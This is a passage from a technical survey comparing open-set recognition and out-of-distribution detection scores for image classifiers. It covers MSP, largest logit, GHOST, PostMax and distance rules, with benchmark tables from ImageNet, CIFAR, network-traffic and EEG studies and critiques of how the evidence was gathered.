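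This requirement stops attacks that raise only one score, but an attack can instead try to match the whole feature pattern of a known class. If it succeeds, the altered image falls inside the accepted ball and the distance threshold does not reject it. Enevoldsen and colleagues cite earlier studies that found OpenMax vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

Scores without a bound are also vulnerable to attack. On TinyImageNet, Enevoldsen and colleagues found that an attacker who knew which images belonged to unknown classes could almost perfectly reverse the ranking by the largest logit, so that unknown images scored above known ones. When the attacker lacked this knowledge and raised every image's score, the ranking largely survived because known and unknown images rose together. Lowering every score damaged the ranking much more. They tested only one dataset and one architecture and did not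 compare the largest logit with a distance threshold, so the experiment does not show which kind of rule is more robust.

In 2019, Boult and colleagues conceded that robustness in image space was still an unsolved problem. This is consistent with the 2016 theorem, which gives no bound on images, but it means that a system with bounded open-space risk can still accept an image that no person would place in a known class.

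### Redefining the risk for deep networks

In their 2020 paper on reciprocal points, Chen and colleagues changed the definition of open space to suit deep networks better. They define the open space of a class as everything outside the region that the class occupies, and divide it into the part that contains the other known classes and an infinite remainder. Training examples can show whether the network confuses known classes, such as dogs and frogs, but not how it behaves in the remainder.

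Chen and colleagues argue that their 2021 version of the method reduces open-space risk, partly on the grounds that unknown classes have short feature vectors. This concerns where unknown inputs fall in feature space, so it is more directly relevant to the FPR than a volume is, but it needs testing on each new set of classes.

*One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (Jang and Kim, 2020) defines open space by the classifier's score instead of by distance from the training examples. Jang and Kim object that balls around the training examples suit only a few older kinds of classifier. In their definition, an accepted point counts as open only if its score is lower than that of every training example of the class by more than a chosen margin.

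We can apply this to the dog class in the plane, using the sigmoid of the dog logit, $1/(1+e^{-\varphi_1})$, as its score. If the lowest-scoring training dog has a logit of 2.5, its score is 0.92. With a margin of 0.05, points scoring above 0.87 do not count as open. A logit threshold of 2 corresponds to a score of 0.88, so the accepted half-plane has no open-space risk, even though it contains (1000, 0).

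Jang and Kim recognise that a linear logit produces such half-spaces, and they object that these are likely to include areas without any training examples of the class. They instead use a small ReLU network for each class, which can draw a more flexible boundary. They prove that the score falls in one direction within each of the network's linear regions. A compact abating probability, however, must fall in every direction, and Hein and colleagues' argument shows that a ReLU network's logit can keep rising along a ray forever. Jang and Kim report better F-measures than earlier deep open-set methods, which supports their classifier, but their version of the risk can be zero for the kind of region that Scheirer and colleagues introduced open-space risk to penalise.

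## Distance or logit on the same network

Comparing the rules requires data, because geometry alone cannot determine which one rejects more unknown inputs. In most published comparisons, however, the new method changes both the training and the score, and sometimes the network as well, so a better result doesn't show which change helped.

*Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training several networks and applying every score to each one. The table below gives the areas under the OSCR curve from one of the paper's ImageNet tests. The columns compare the MSP with GHOST, a score that normalises the logits, and the rows compare ordinary training with training that adds an extra output for known unknowns.

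| Training | MSP | GHOST |
|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | 0.649 | 0.691 |
| Extra class for known unknowns | 0.685 | 0.722 |

A paper that compared only the old system (0.649) with the new one (0.722) would report a gain of 0.073. If $M(f, g)$ is the result of training $f$ with score $g$, the gain has two parts:

$$\big[M(f_{\text{new}}, g_{\text{old}}) - M(f_{\text{old}}, g_{\text{old}})\big] + \big[M(f_{\text{new}}, g_{\text{new}}) - M(f_{\text{new}}, g_{\text{old}})\big]$$

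Here the new training contributes 0.036 and the new score 0.037. If we change the score before the training, the score contributes 0.042 and the training 0.031. How much a score helps therefore depends somewhat on the network, and we need the full grid to measure the difference.

### Five methods on ImageNet

The ImageNet tests come from Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022), in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*. Other ImageNet tests treated all 1,000 categories as known and provided no known unknowns. Palechor and colleagues used WordNet, a tree of concepts, to build three protocols, which include the two dog-breed tests described earlier:

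| Protocol | Known classes | Known unknowns | Unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | All dog breeds | Other four-legged animals | Distant things such as devices, vehicles and food |
| P2 | Some hunting dogs | Other hunting dogs | Other four-legged animals |
| P3 | Classes from several varied groups | Other classes from the same groups | Further classes from the same groups |

In P1, telling the known classes apart is hard but rejecting the unknown ones should be easy. P3 is the reverse.

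For their 2024 evaluation, Bisgin and colleagues trained three ResNet-50 networks on each protocol and applied five methods to each network. One network was trained only on the known classes, one had a background class for the known unknowns, and one used the entropic open-set loss.

Four of the methods (MSP, the largest logit, OpenMax and the Extreme Value Machine) leave the network unchanged. The fifth, PROSER, fine-tunes it, so its results reflect both the fine-tuning and the score. PROSER mixes the intermediate features of images from two known classes, treats the mixtures as examples of unknown classes, and trains extra outputs to recognise them.

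For the networks trained only on known classes, these are the AUROC and the CCR at an FPR of 10%:

| Method | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.881 / 0.550 | 0.773 / 0.440 | 0.801 / 0.540 |
| Largest logit | 0.969 / 0.656 | 0.852 / 0.501 | 0.836 / 0.519 |
| OpenMax | 0.920 / 0.616 | 0.759 / 0.416 | 0.810 / 0.546 |
| Extreme Value Machine | 0.916 / 0.589 | 0.820 / 0.452 | 0.815 / 0.524 |
| PROSER | 0.880 / 0.585 | 0.798 / 0.474 | 0.795 / 0.518 |

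The largest logit had the highest AUROC on all three protocols, but on P3 its CCR was lower than the MSP's. The MSP probably compares better on CCR than on AUROC because it tends to reject mislabelled images first, as it appeared to do on TinyImageNet. Bisgin and colleagues conclude that no method improved much on the MSP when known and unknown classes were similar.

OpenMax did best where the unknown classes were distant and few false acceptances were allowed. On P1, its CCR was 0.554 at an FPR of 1%, against 0.503 for the largest logit. At an FPR of 0.1%, the CCRs were 0.279 and 0.142. Bisgin and colleagues suggest that OpenMax handles distant unknowns well because it models only distances within each class.

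The Extreme Value Machine also needs distances to other classes, and Bisgin and colleagues tuned it on known unknowns that, in P1, were quite unlike the unknown classes. How far it fell behind the MSP on P1 depended on the network, though they call it highly inferior. At an FPR of 1%, the Extreme Value Machine's CCR was 0.307 and the MSP's was 0.319 on the network trained only on known classes, compared with 0.031 and 0.408 on the one trained with the entropic loss.

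Both distance methods used cosine distance, so these results say nothing about the value of a bounded region.

### Correcting the logit for feature length

The largest logit relies on unknown inputs having short feature vectors. Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced *PostMax* in 2024 after finding the opposite on large-scale data, where unknown inputs had longer vectors than known ones. *SmoothOperator* gives its score as

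$$s(x) = \Psi\left(\frac{\max_c z_c(x)}{\lVert \varphi(x) \rVert}\right)$$

$\Psi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a generalised Pareto distribution, which also comes from extreme value theory. PostMax fits one curve for all classes, using the normalised logits of the training images that the network classified correctly. $\Psi$ turns the score into a probability. Because it never decreases, it cannot reverse the order of two inputs, so any improvement in ranking comes from the division.

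If the last layer has no constant terms, dividing a logit by the feature length leaves $\lVert w_c \rVert \cos\theta_c$, which depends only on the direction of the feature vector. Suppose all weight vectors have length 1, and a dog, from a known class, has a feature length of 10 and a cosine of 0.8 with its class, so its largest logit is 8. A raccoon, from an unknown class, with a length of 20 and a cosine of 0.5 has a largest logit of 10, which wrongly ranks it above the dog. PostMax compares 0.8 with 0.5 and ranks them correctly. But if the raccoon has a length of 5 and a cosine of 0.85, its largest logit is 4.25, which correctly ranks it below the dog, while PostMax ranks it above.

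*GHOST* instead corrects the logit with a separate model for each class. It computes the mean $\mu_{k,d}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{k,d}$ of every feature $d$ over the correctly classified training images of class $k$. For a new input with predicted class $k$, the score is

$$s(x) = \frac{z_k(x)}{\sum_d |\varphi_d(x) - \mu_{k,d}| / \sigma_{k,d}}$$

The denominator adds up how many standard deviations each feature lies from its class mean. The same deviation therefore adds more to the denominator for a class whose training images are all alike than for a varied one. An input with an unusually long feature vector gets a larger logit but also a larger denominator.

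PostMax leaves the accepted region unbounded. At any threshold, if it accepts a point, it also accepts every point farther out in the same direction, so the region is a set of infinite cones.

The threshold determines whether the region GHOST accepts is bounded. In the earlier plane, where the dog logit is $\varphi_1$, suppose the dogs have a mean of (3, 0) and a standard deviation of 0.5 in both features. The point (1000, 0) has a logit of 1,000 and lies 1,994 standard deviations from the mean, so its score is 1,000/1,994, or about 0.50. With a threshold of 1, GHOST rejects this point and, along the horizontal axis, accepts only points between 2 and 6. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 makes it accept the point and everything beyond it on that axis.

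In general, the region is bounded if the threshold exceeds the largest value of $|w_{k,d}|\,\sigma_{k,d}$ over all classes and features, which is 0.5 in the example. In a real network, an ordinary dog deviates slightly on thousands of features, and together these deviations lower its score. A threshold low enough to accept most dogs will probably fall below that largest value, which leaves the region unbounded.

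### Five scores on one network

Van den Bergh and colleagues compared PostMax and GHOST with the older scores on the same networks. The next table gives the AUROC and the CCR at an FPR of 1% after ordinary cross-entropy training:

| Score | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.937 / 0.638 | 0.916 / 0.542 | 0.953 / 0.534 | 0.801 / 0.218 | 0.864 / 0.214 |
| Largest logit | 0.966 / 0.725 | 0.945 / 0.611 | 0.985 / 0.641 | 0.878 / 0.250 | 0.877 / 0.146 |
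| OpenMax | 0.945 / 0.678 | 0.927 / 0.584 | 0.987 / 0.650 | 0.834 / 0.245 | 0.864 / 0.209 |
| PostMax | 0.947 / 0.646 | 0.923 / 0.518 | 0.980 / 0.659 | 0.882 / 0.305 | 0.887 / 0.177 |
| GHOST | 0.951 / 0.281 | 0.918 / 0.116 | 0.991 / 0.714 | 0.889 / 0.303 | 0.886 / 0.201 |

In the CIFAR tests with four known classes, the largest logit did best on both measures. GHOST had a respectable AUROC but failed at a low FPR. On ImageNet, GHOST or PostMax had the highest AUROC, but the better of the two beat the largest logit by only 0.006 to 0.011. The study reports no repeated ImageNet runs, so these small leads are weak evidence. The CIFAR and ImageNet tests also used different network architectures, so the number of classes may not explain the change in ranking.

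The results depended more clearly on the kind of unknown class. At an FPR of 1%, GHOST's CCR was 0.18 higher than the MSP's against the distant unknowns of P1. Against the similar unknowns of P3, the MSP had the highest CCR of the five scores and the largest logit had the lowest.

Training with adversarial reciprocal points hardly affected these comparisons. On P2, the AUROC of MSP rose from 0.801 to 0.807, and that of GHOST stayed at 0.889. When training used only known classes, the choice of score mattered far more on this protocol than the choice between these two losses.

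A different network can reverse the order of the two simplest scores. The tests in *GHOST* include MAE-H, a large vision transformer, with the easy and hard ImageNet unknowns and a third collection called NINCO. The AUROCs were:

| Score | Easy | Hard | NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Largest logit | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| GHOST | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

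The MSP beat the largest logit on all three sets, as one would expect if unknown inputs had longer feature vectors on this network. The distance to the nearest training examples was the best of these scores on the easy unknowns and the worst on the hard ones. GHOST dropped by only 0.03 from the easy unknowns to the hard ones.

Researchers disagree about whether unknown inputs typically produce longer vectors. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, object that PostMax relies on this pattern, which contradicts other observations and need not hold. Van den Bergh and colleagues found shorter vectors for unknown inputs on P3, yet PostMax had the highest AUROC there.

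The original explanation for PostMax therefore cannot account for its success on P3. Using only a vector's direction may help for other reasons. Van den Bergh and colleagues also divide by the length plus 1, which still lowers the scores of very short vectors.

### When training shrinks the known classes

Training on known unknowns can change which score works best. The entropic open-set and objectosphere losses shorten the feature vectors of known unknowns. If some known unknowns closely resemble a known class, the network may also shorten that class's vectors, which Van den Bergh and colleagues call *magnitude collapse*. The shortened vectors overlap near the origin with those of the known unknowns, the unknown classes and other known classes.

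Outlier exposure is the entropic open-set loss with an adjustable weight for the known unknowns. Feature lengths collapsed under both outlier exposure and objectosphere on P3, where all three groups of classes are similar. Known classes with shorter average vectors also had lower CCRs, and differences in length accounted for up to 38% of the variation in CCR between classes.

Van den Bergh and colleagues reproduced the collapse with handwritten digits as the known classes and the letters a to m as known unknowns. A handwritten 1 can look exactly like an "i" or an "l". After ordinary training, the system accepted and correctly labelled 94% to 98% of the 1s, depending on the score. After objectosphere training, that rate fell to 58% to 89% for the 1s but stayed above 97% for digits other than 1 and 9.

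The AUROCs on P3 show how training and score interact:

| Training | MSP | Largest logit | PostMax | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | 0.864 | 0.877 | 0.887 | 0.886 |
| Extra class | 0.865 | 0.885 | 0.895 | 0.894 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.875 | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.878 |
| Objectosphere | 0.878 | 0.876 | 0.863 | 0.884 |

Replacing the MSP with PostMax raised the AUROC by 0.023 after ordinary training but lowered it by 0.015 after objectosphere training. PostMax divides the logit by a length that the objectosphere loss has pushed towards zero for many inputs, including some known ones. In the original formula, dividing by a length below 1 would enlarge the logit, so van den Bergh and colleagues add 1. They also tried multiplying by the length, but the problem remained. GHOST was less sensitive, though its gain over the MSP was much smaller than after ordinary training.

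Van den Bergh and colleagues describe the loss of information as irreversible, since no score can separate classes whose features overlap. On average, though, the damage was modest. Objectosphere lowered accuracy on the known classes of P3 from 85.7% to 84.9%, and the AUROC of the MSP rose. These averages don't show that the harm fell mainly on known classes that resembled the known unknowns.

Their remedy is to train with an extra class for the known unknowns, then apply PostMax or GHOST only to the logits of the known classes. The extra class prevents the collapse because the network must now assign known unknowns to it with high probability. To reach a probability of 0.99, a logit must exceed every other logit by at least $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$. If the gap grows by 0.5 for each unit of feature length, the feature vector must be at least 9.2 units long. Under the entropic loss, by contrast,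 a known unknown can reach the minimum loss with a feature vector of length zero.

Results depend on both how the network is trained and how its outputs are scored. With a threshold chosen on validation images, the extra-class network scored by the MSP handled only 70.7% of all P3 test images correctly, compared with 78.2% for ordinary training. Scoring the same network with PostMax raised this to 79.4%. A network trained with the extra class can still recognize some known classes poorly. In the digit experiment, its CCR for the 1s fell to 67% with the worst-performing scoring method.

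This recommendation conflicts with the 2024 evaluation by Bisgin and colleagues, all four of whom also worked on the later paper. They found that the background class almost always performed worse than the entropic loss, but they had given the known unknowns less weight when training the background class, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the loss. The 2026 networks were also trained with a different optimiser and were more accurate. Part of the disagreement disappears when the methods use the same score, since outlier exposure still has a higher AUROC than the extra class on P3 when both use the MSP.

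The problem did not show up on small benchmarks. On CIFAR+10, objectosphere raised the MSP's AUROC from 0.937 to 0.980, probably because the known unknowns there were not very similar to the four known classes.

### Network traffic and brain recordings

Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, compared four rejection rules on encrypted network traffic. The task was to recognise which application produced a flow of packets without reading its contents. Microsoft Teams, the game Teamfight Tactics and the streaming service GeForce Now served as the unknown applications. All four rules used the same frozen network, and these are averages over 15 runs:

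| Rule | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the nearest prototype | 0.929 | 0.359 |
| MSP | 0.855 | 0.559 |
| Energy score | 0.896 | 0.361 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.935 | 0.328 |

The paper's text gives false acceptance rates of 0.34 for the prototype rule and 0.61 for the MSP, but the gap is smaller in the table of 15 runs. Sharma and colleagues conclude that rejecting by distance substantially outperforms a softmax threshold, and that the prototype rule and Mahalanobis distance are statistically indistinguishable.

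The comparison did not include the largest logit. The closest rule tested was the energy score, $\ln\sum_c e^{z_c}$, which exceeds the largest logit by at most the logarithm of the number of classes. For the raccoon's logits of 4, 1 and 0, the energy score is 4.07. The energy score and the prototype rule had almost the same FPR95. The experiment therefore gives good evidence against softmax normalisation but little evidence that distance beats an unnormalised logit score. The prototype rule depends only on direction, so its success cannot come from a bounded region.

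When Sharma and colleagues removed all the training terms meant to shape the clusters, the prototype rule's AUROC rose from 0.919 to 0.949 and its false acceptance rate fell from 0.341 to 0.252. They had expected training for compact, well-separated classes to explain the rule's advantage. Across five versions of the network, greater separation between known classes correlated with worse rejection (correlation −0.88).

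Their explanation is that spreading the known classes apart leaves less empty space for unknown inputs to fall into. This seriously challenges training for distance, but the five versions also differ in other ways, so they cannot establish the cause. The 15 runs also do not show whether the results would hold for other unknown applications.

The EEG study *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* does include the largest logit. In each round, the researchers trained a network on three of four common seizure types and applied seven scores to it. They tested rejection of four rare types and, separately, of the common type they had left out. The average AUROCs over three runs were:

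| Score | Rare types | Left-out common type |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.662 | 0.544 |
| Energy score | 0.642 | 0.583 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.634 | 0.561 |
| Largest logit | 0.626 | 0.581 |
| COSTARR | 0.612 | 0.582 |
| GHOST | 0.594 | 0.575 |
| MSP | 0.551 | 0.568 |

Mahalanobis distance was best on the rare types and worst on the left-out type, much as nearest-neighbour distance did well on the easy ImageNet unknowns and badly on the hard ones. The researchers suggest that the rare types may lie farther from the training classes in feature space. That would fit a pattern where distance helps most against unknown classes unlike the known ones. However, the leading scores differed by no more than the variation between runs, and the researchers do not claim a reliable ranking.

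They also warn that a score may be detecting new patients instead of new seizure types. This cannot fully explain the results, because the known seizures in the test came from new patients too. But only 17 patients had the rare types, so the scores may reflect peculiarities of those patients as much as the seizures themselves.

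## Open-set methods and OOD detectors on the same benchmarks

The seven scores in *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* come from two research communities. GHOST and COSTARR were developed for open-set recognition, and the energy and nearest-neighbour scores for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Each score is a number computed from a trained network and an input, so any of them can be used for either task.

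### One problem or two

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, argue that the two fields essentially pursue the same goal, and that the separate names have led researchers to develop and compare methods on separate benchmarks. They even define OOD detection through open-space risk, with probabilities in place of the volumes that Scheirer and colleagues used. If $f(x)$ is 1 for an accepted input and 0 for a rejected one, their risk is

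$$R(f) = \frac{\int f(x)\,p_{\text{unknown}}(x)\,dx}{\int f(x)\,p_{\text{unknown}}(x)\,dx + \int f(x)\,p_{\text{known}}(x)\,dx} = \frac{\text{FPR}}{\text{FPR} + \text{TPR}}$$

where TPR is the true positive rate. A detector that accepts 95% of known inputs and 20% of unknown ones has a risk of 0.20/1.15, or 0.17. Unlike a volume, this number depends directly on how often the detector accepts unknown inputs, but nobody can compute it without a sample of them. It is also a poor target by itself, since a detector that accepts one known image in a thousand and no unknown ones has zero risk. Zhang and colleagues report AUROC instead.

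*OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the same benchmark, defines open-set recognition as accurately classifying known classes while detecting unknown ones. Zhang and colleagues ask both of an ideal OOD system too, which weakens the argument that classification sets the fields apart, though they treat detection as the part that needs special study. In practice, the fields differ in their measures, since a study that reports only AUROC has not tested the whole open-set task.

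The other argument is that open-set unknowns resemble the known classes, since they usually come from the same dataset. This difference between benchmarks matters only if methods that do well on one kind do badly on the other. Barcina-Blanco and colleagues list several differences between the fields but still say that OOD techniques can perform open-set recognition.

### Crossing the methods

In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) ran methods from both fields on both kinds of test. They trained ResNet-18 networks in three ways: with cross-entropy, with adversarial reciprocal points and generated images, and with outlier exposure, which trains on known unknowns. They then applied about a dozen scores to each. Vaze and Han had also worked on the 2021 paper that argued for the largest logit.

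The OOD tests used one network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, with six other datasets as the OOD data, including images of house numbers, textures and scenes. The open-set tests used the usual splits of CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, plus CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, with a separate network for each.

The energy score, which Sharma and colleagues applied to network traffic, is closely related to the largest logit. If $p_{\max}$ is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), then

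$$\ln\sum_c e^{z_c} = \max_c z_c - \ln p_{\max}$$

so the energy score equals the largest logit plus a term that vanishes as the MSP approaches 1. That term is only 0.07 for the raccoon in the first example, but about 0.7 for the husky whose "dog" and "wolf" logits tie. When one logit dominates every input, the two scores therefore rank inputs almost identically.

These are the average AUROCs over five runs:

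| Training | Score | OOD tests | Open-set tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | MSP | 0.934 | 0.889 |
| Cross-entropy | Largest logit | 0.944 | 0.903 |
| Cross-entropy | Energy | 0.945 | 0.903 |
| Reciprocal points | MSP | 0.931 | 0.913 |
| Reciprocal points | Largest logit | 0.951 | 0.923 |
| Reciprocal points | Energy | 0.952 | 0.917 |
| Outlier exposure | MSP | 0.986 | 0.932 |
| Outlier exposure | Largest logit | 0.986 | 0.936 |
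| Outlier exposure | Energy | 0.986 | 0.928 |

With the largest logit, the three training methods rank the same in both columns, with outlier exposure first, reciprocal points second and cross-entropy third. But on TinyImageNet, the hardest open-set test, outlier exposure scored 0.802, below cross-entropy at 0.813 and reciprocal points at 0.848. The reciprocal-point network beat the cross-entropy network on the OOD tests even though it classified CIFAR-10 less accurately, at 91.0% against 95.5%.

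Wang and colleagues describe the correlation between performance in the two settings as strong. The rank correlation computed from their averages, where 1 means both settings rank the scores identically, is 0.83 after cross-entropy training and 0.95 after training with reciprocal points, but only about 0.46 after outlier exposure.

Some methods are clear exceptions to the pattern, doing well on OOD tests but poorly on open-set tests. On the cross-entropy network, a learned variant of ODIN had the best OOD average, 0.972, but its open-set average of 0.862 was below that of the plain MSP. GradNorm, which scores an input by the size of the network's gradients, reached 0.994 on the OOD tests after outlier exposure but only 0.606 on TinyImageNet.

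A change in training can also hurt OOD detection without hurting open-set recognition. *Mixup* trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. Adding it to cross-entropy training lowered the largest logit's OOD average from 0.944 to 0.866, while its open-set average rose slightly, from 0.903 to 0.907. Wang and colleagues suggest that Mixup spreads confidence over two classes and so lowers the largest activations. That may be right, but it does not explain why only the OOD average fell. Good methods tend to transfer between the two settings, but it is risky to choose a particular method without testing it on the relevant kind of unknown.

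The networks' activations may explain why results can differ between the settings. In the early layers, which respond to edges and textures, unknown CIFAR-10 classes produced almost the same peak activations as known ones, and differences appeared only in later layers. House numbers produced activations that differed from those of CIFAR-10 images in the early layers but were more similar in later ones. A score that picks up low-level image statistics can therefore reject house numbers but fail to reject an unknown CIFAR-10 class such as cat.

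### New classes and new appearances

Most OOD tests combine semantic and covariate shift. Wang and colleagues therefore built a larger benchmark that tests them separately. It takes its new classes from the Semantic Shift Benchmark. For new appearances of known classes, it uses ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and similar corruptions to photographs, and ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions. It also includes Waterbirds, in which known birds appear against different backgrounds. The next table gives AUROCs for a ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy:

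| Test | MSP | Largest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images | 0.646 | 0.679 | 0.681 |
| Artistic renditions | 0.805 | 0.867 | 0.870 |
| New ImageNet categories, easy | 0.802 | 0.803 | 0.798 |
| New ImageNet categories, hard | 0.750 | 0.751 | 0.750 |
| New bird species, easy | 0.881 | 0.883 | 0.888 |
| New bird species, hard | 0.794 | 0.793 | 0.791 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that scores sensitive to feature length, such as the largest logit and energy, consistently do best, but their results support this only for corrupted images and artistic renditions, where these scores clearly beat the MSP. On new classes, the three scores practically tie. This tie doesn't hold on every benchmark, since the largest logit brings larger gains on the ImageNet protocols of Palechor and colleagues.

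For an open-set system, a high AUROC on artistic renditions may be a fault, since a drawing of a dog should get the label "dog". Rejecting it helps only if the classifier would have labelled it wrongly. To account for this, Wang and colleagues propose *outlier-aware accuracy*, the share of test images that the system either labels correctly and accepts or labels wrongly and rejects. The cross-entropy network's score, averaged over thresholds, was 0.661 with the MSP, 0.658 with the largest logit and 0.655 with energy. The differences are tiny, but the length-sensitive scores no longer lead.

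Zhang and colleagues tested detectors in a setting they call *full-spectrum* detection, which counts corrupted, artistic and resampled images of known classes as known and penalizes detectors for flagging them. On ImageNet, this lowered the MSP's AUROC against similar unknown classes from 0.760 to 0.608, and most methods lost more than 0.10. Many detectors were apparently reacting to unfamiliar appearance as much as to unfamiliar classes.

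### Near and far unknowns

OpenOOD v1.5 covers about 40 methods under one protocol, with separate validation images for tuning. It divides the unknowns into a *near* group and a *far* group. For CIFAR-10, the near group consists of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which also show objects, and the far group consists of digits, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the near group consists of NINCO and the hard set from the Semantic Shift Benchmark, and the far group includes textures and photographs from iNaturalist. Because it has a near group, the benchmark is a reasonable test of open-set recognition on a larger scale than the usual splits.

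The *nearest-neighbour score* is the distance from an input's feature vector to its $k$-th nearest training example, with a short distance counting as familiar. *Relative Mahalanobis distance* subtracts the input's distance from the training data as a whole from its distance to the nearest class. Each cell gives the near and far AUROCs:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 200 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
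|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.833 / 0.901 | 0.760 / 0.852 |
| OpenMax | 0.876 / 0.896 | 0.803 / 0.902 | 0.748 / 0.893 |
| Reciprocal points | 0.874 / 0.893 | 0.820 / 0.892 | 0.763 / 0.855 |
| Largest logit | 0.875 / 0.911 | 0.829 / 0.911 | 0.765 / 0.896 |
| Energy | 0.876 / 0.912 | 0.825 / 0.909 | 0.759 / 0.895 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.816 / 0.932 | 0.711 / 0.902 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 / 0.897 | 0.619 / 0.747 | 0.554 / 0.743 |
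| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 / 0.922 | 0.826 / 0.881 | 0.770 / 0.864 |

Whether a method comes from open-set recognition or OOD detection is a poor guide to how well it does on these benchmarks. OpenMax and reciprocal points, both from open-set recognition, do not lead on near unknowns, which are that field's main concern. On near unknowns, the MSP, the largest logit and energy are within 0.008 of each other on each benchmark. The largest logit and energy lead the MSP by more than 0.04 only on the far unknowns of the full ImageNet test. Reciprocal points do poorly here but showed gains in the study by Wang and colleagues, who used generated images and trained for twice as long.

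The performance of distance scores depends much more on the kind of unknown. The nearest-neighbour score does best on CIFAR-10 and has the highest far AUROC in every column of this table. On the near unknowns of the full ImageNet test, however, it falls well below the MSP. The MAE-H network showed the same pattern earlier. This is probably because, with 1,000 varied classes, a photograph of an unlisted animal can land close to some training example, while a texture usually does not.

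Ordinary Mahalanobis distance hardly beats chance on the same near unknowns. The relative version subtracts the squared distance to the mean of the whole dataset from the squared distance to the nearest class mean. It does far better because the subtraction discounts features that make an input unusual in general without separating the classes. But the subtraction can also remove the bound that the ordinary distance places on the accepted region. If the class means differ only in the first feature, and the second feature has the same spread within every class as in the whole dataset, moving far out along the second feature adds equally to both squared distances, and the additions cancel. A system using the relative score can therefore accept points arbitrarily far from the training data.

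No method was best on every benchmark. ASH, which removes most of a network's late activations before scoring, reached 0.782 on near and 0.957 on far unknowns in the full ImageNet test, but only 0.753 and 0.785 on CIFAR-10. Specialised training did better than scores applied to an ordinary network on the CIFAR benchmarks, but worse on the full ImageNet test. Two vision transformers with about 81% accuracy showed no clear advantage over a ResNet-50 with 76%, which is further evidence that accuracy alone does not determine how well a network rejects unknowns. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the existing scores suit convolutional networks better.

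ImageNet's classes are too varied for an obvious division by meaning, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the unknown datasets into near and far by how difficult they were for the detectors. Near unknowns are therefore harder on ImageNet partly because of how the groups were defined.

Compute and memory requirements may matter more than a difference of 0.01. The MSP and the largest logit add almost no compute or memory to an ordinary prediction, while the nearest-neighbour score requires storing and searching the training features. Zhang and colleagues note that stored features can also expose the training data to privacy attacks.

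### Outlier exposure and the choice of outliers

Outlier exposure, the entropic open-set loss with an adjustable weight, gave the best results at small scale in the 2024 study. Its success there depended on the outliers, a collection of 300,000 random images. At large scale, Wang and colleagues used scene photographs from Places or YFCC15M, a collection of some 15 million photographs. With the largest logit as the score, the AUROCs were:

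| Training | New ImageNet categories, easy / hard | New bird species, easy / hard | Artistic renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.803 / 0.751 | 0.883 / 0.793 | 0.867 |
| Reciprocal points | 0.799 / 0.746 | 0.835 / 0.755 | 0.828 |
| Outlier exposure, Places | 0.824 / 0.756 | 0.792 / 0.738 | 0.805 |
| Outlier exposure, YFCC15M | 0.794 / 0.726 | 0.752 / 0.703 | 0.820 |

Using Places slightly improved rejection of new ImageNet categories but worsened every other result in the table. Its photographs of streets and kitchens contain little that would help a network distinguish bird species.

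The small networks provide a cleaner test because Wang and colleagues could change the outliers and keep the rest the same. When they replaced the 300,000 random images with YFCC15M, the largest logit's open-set average fell from 0.936 to 0.886, below the 0.903 of a network trained without outliers. The network trained with YFCC15M still scored 0.976 on the OOD tests, well above cross-entropy, so the same outliers improved OOD detection but worsened open-set recognition.

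Wang and colleagues measured how far the test unknowns were from the training outliers by rescaling the feature vectors and averaging the distances from each unknown to its nearest outliers. Outlier exposure performed worse as this distance increased, and a different measure of distance between datasets gave the same trend. The datasets also differ in difficulty, so the correlation does not prove that distance caused the decline, but together with the results of changing the outliers it makes a convincing case.

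In the OpenOOD results with CIFAR-100 as the known classes, outlier exposure raised the near AUROC from the MSP's 0.803 to 0.883. The training outliers came from ImageNet categories that did not appear in the test, but they looked much like the TinyImageNet images in the near group. On the 200-class ImageNet test, where the outliers were the other 800 ImageNet classes, the near AUROC rose from 0.833 to 0.848, but the far AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.890. Outliers that resemble the known classes can therefore help against similar unknowns without helping against distant ones. Collecting such outliers requires already knowing a good deal about what the system will encounter.

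### Faults in the test sets

A dataset chosen as "unknown" may contain known classes. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from TinyImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 for this reason when they prepared tests for CIFAR networks. Other researchers had built NINCO by checking 5,879 images by hand, after finding errors in earlier test sets for ImageNet.

A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose a tenth of the "unknown" images show known classes and score like other known images. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.95 then appears to have

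$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.905$$

because the hidden known images outrank the labelled ones only half the time. FPR95 suffers more. Even a perfect detector would show an FPR95 of 9.5%, since it correctly accepts 95% of the hidden known images. Comparisons at an FPR of 1% would be meaningless on such a test.

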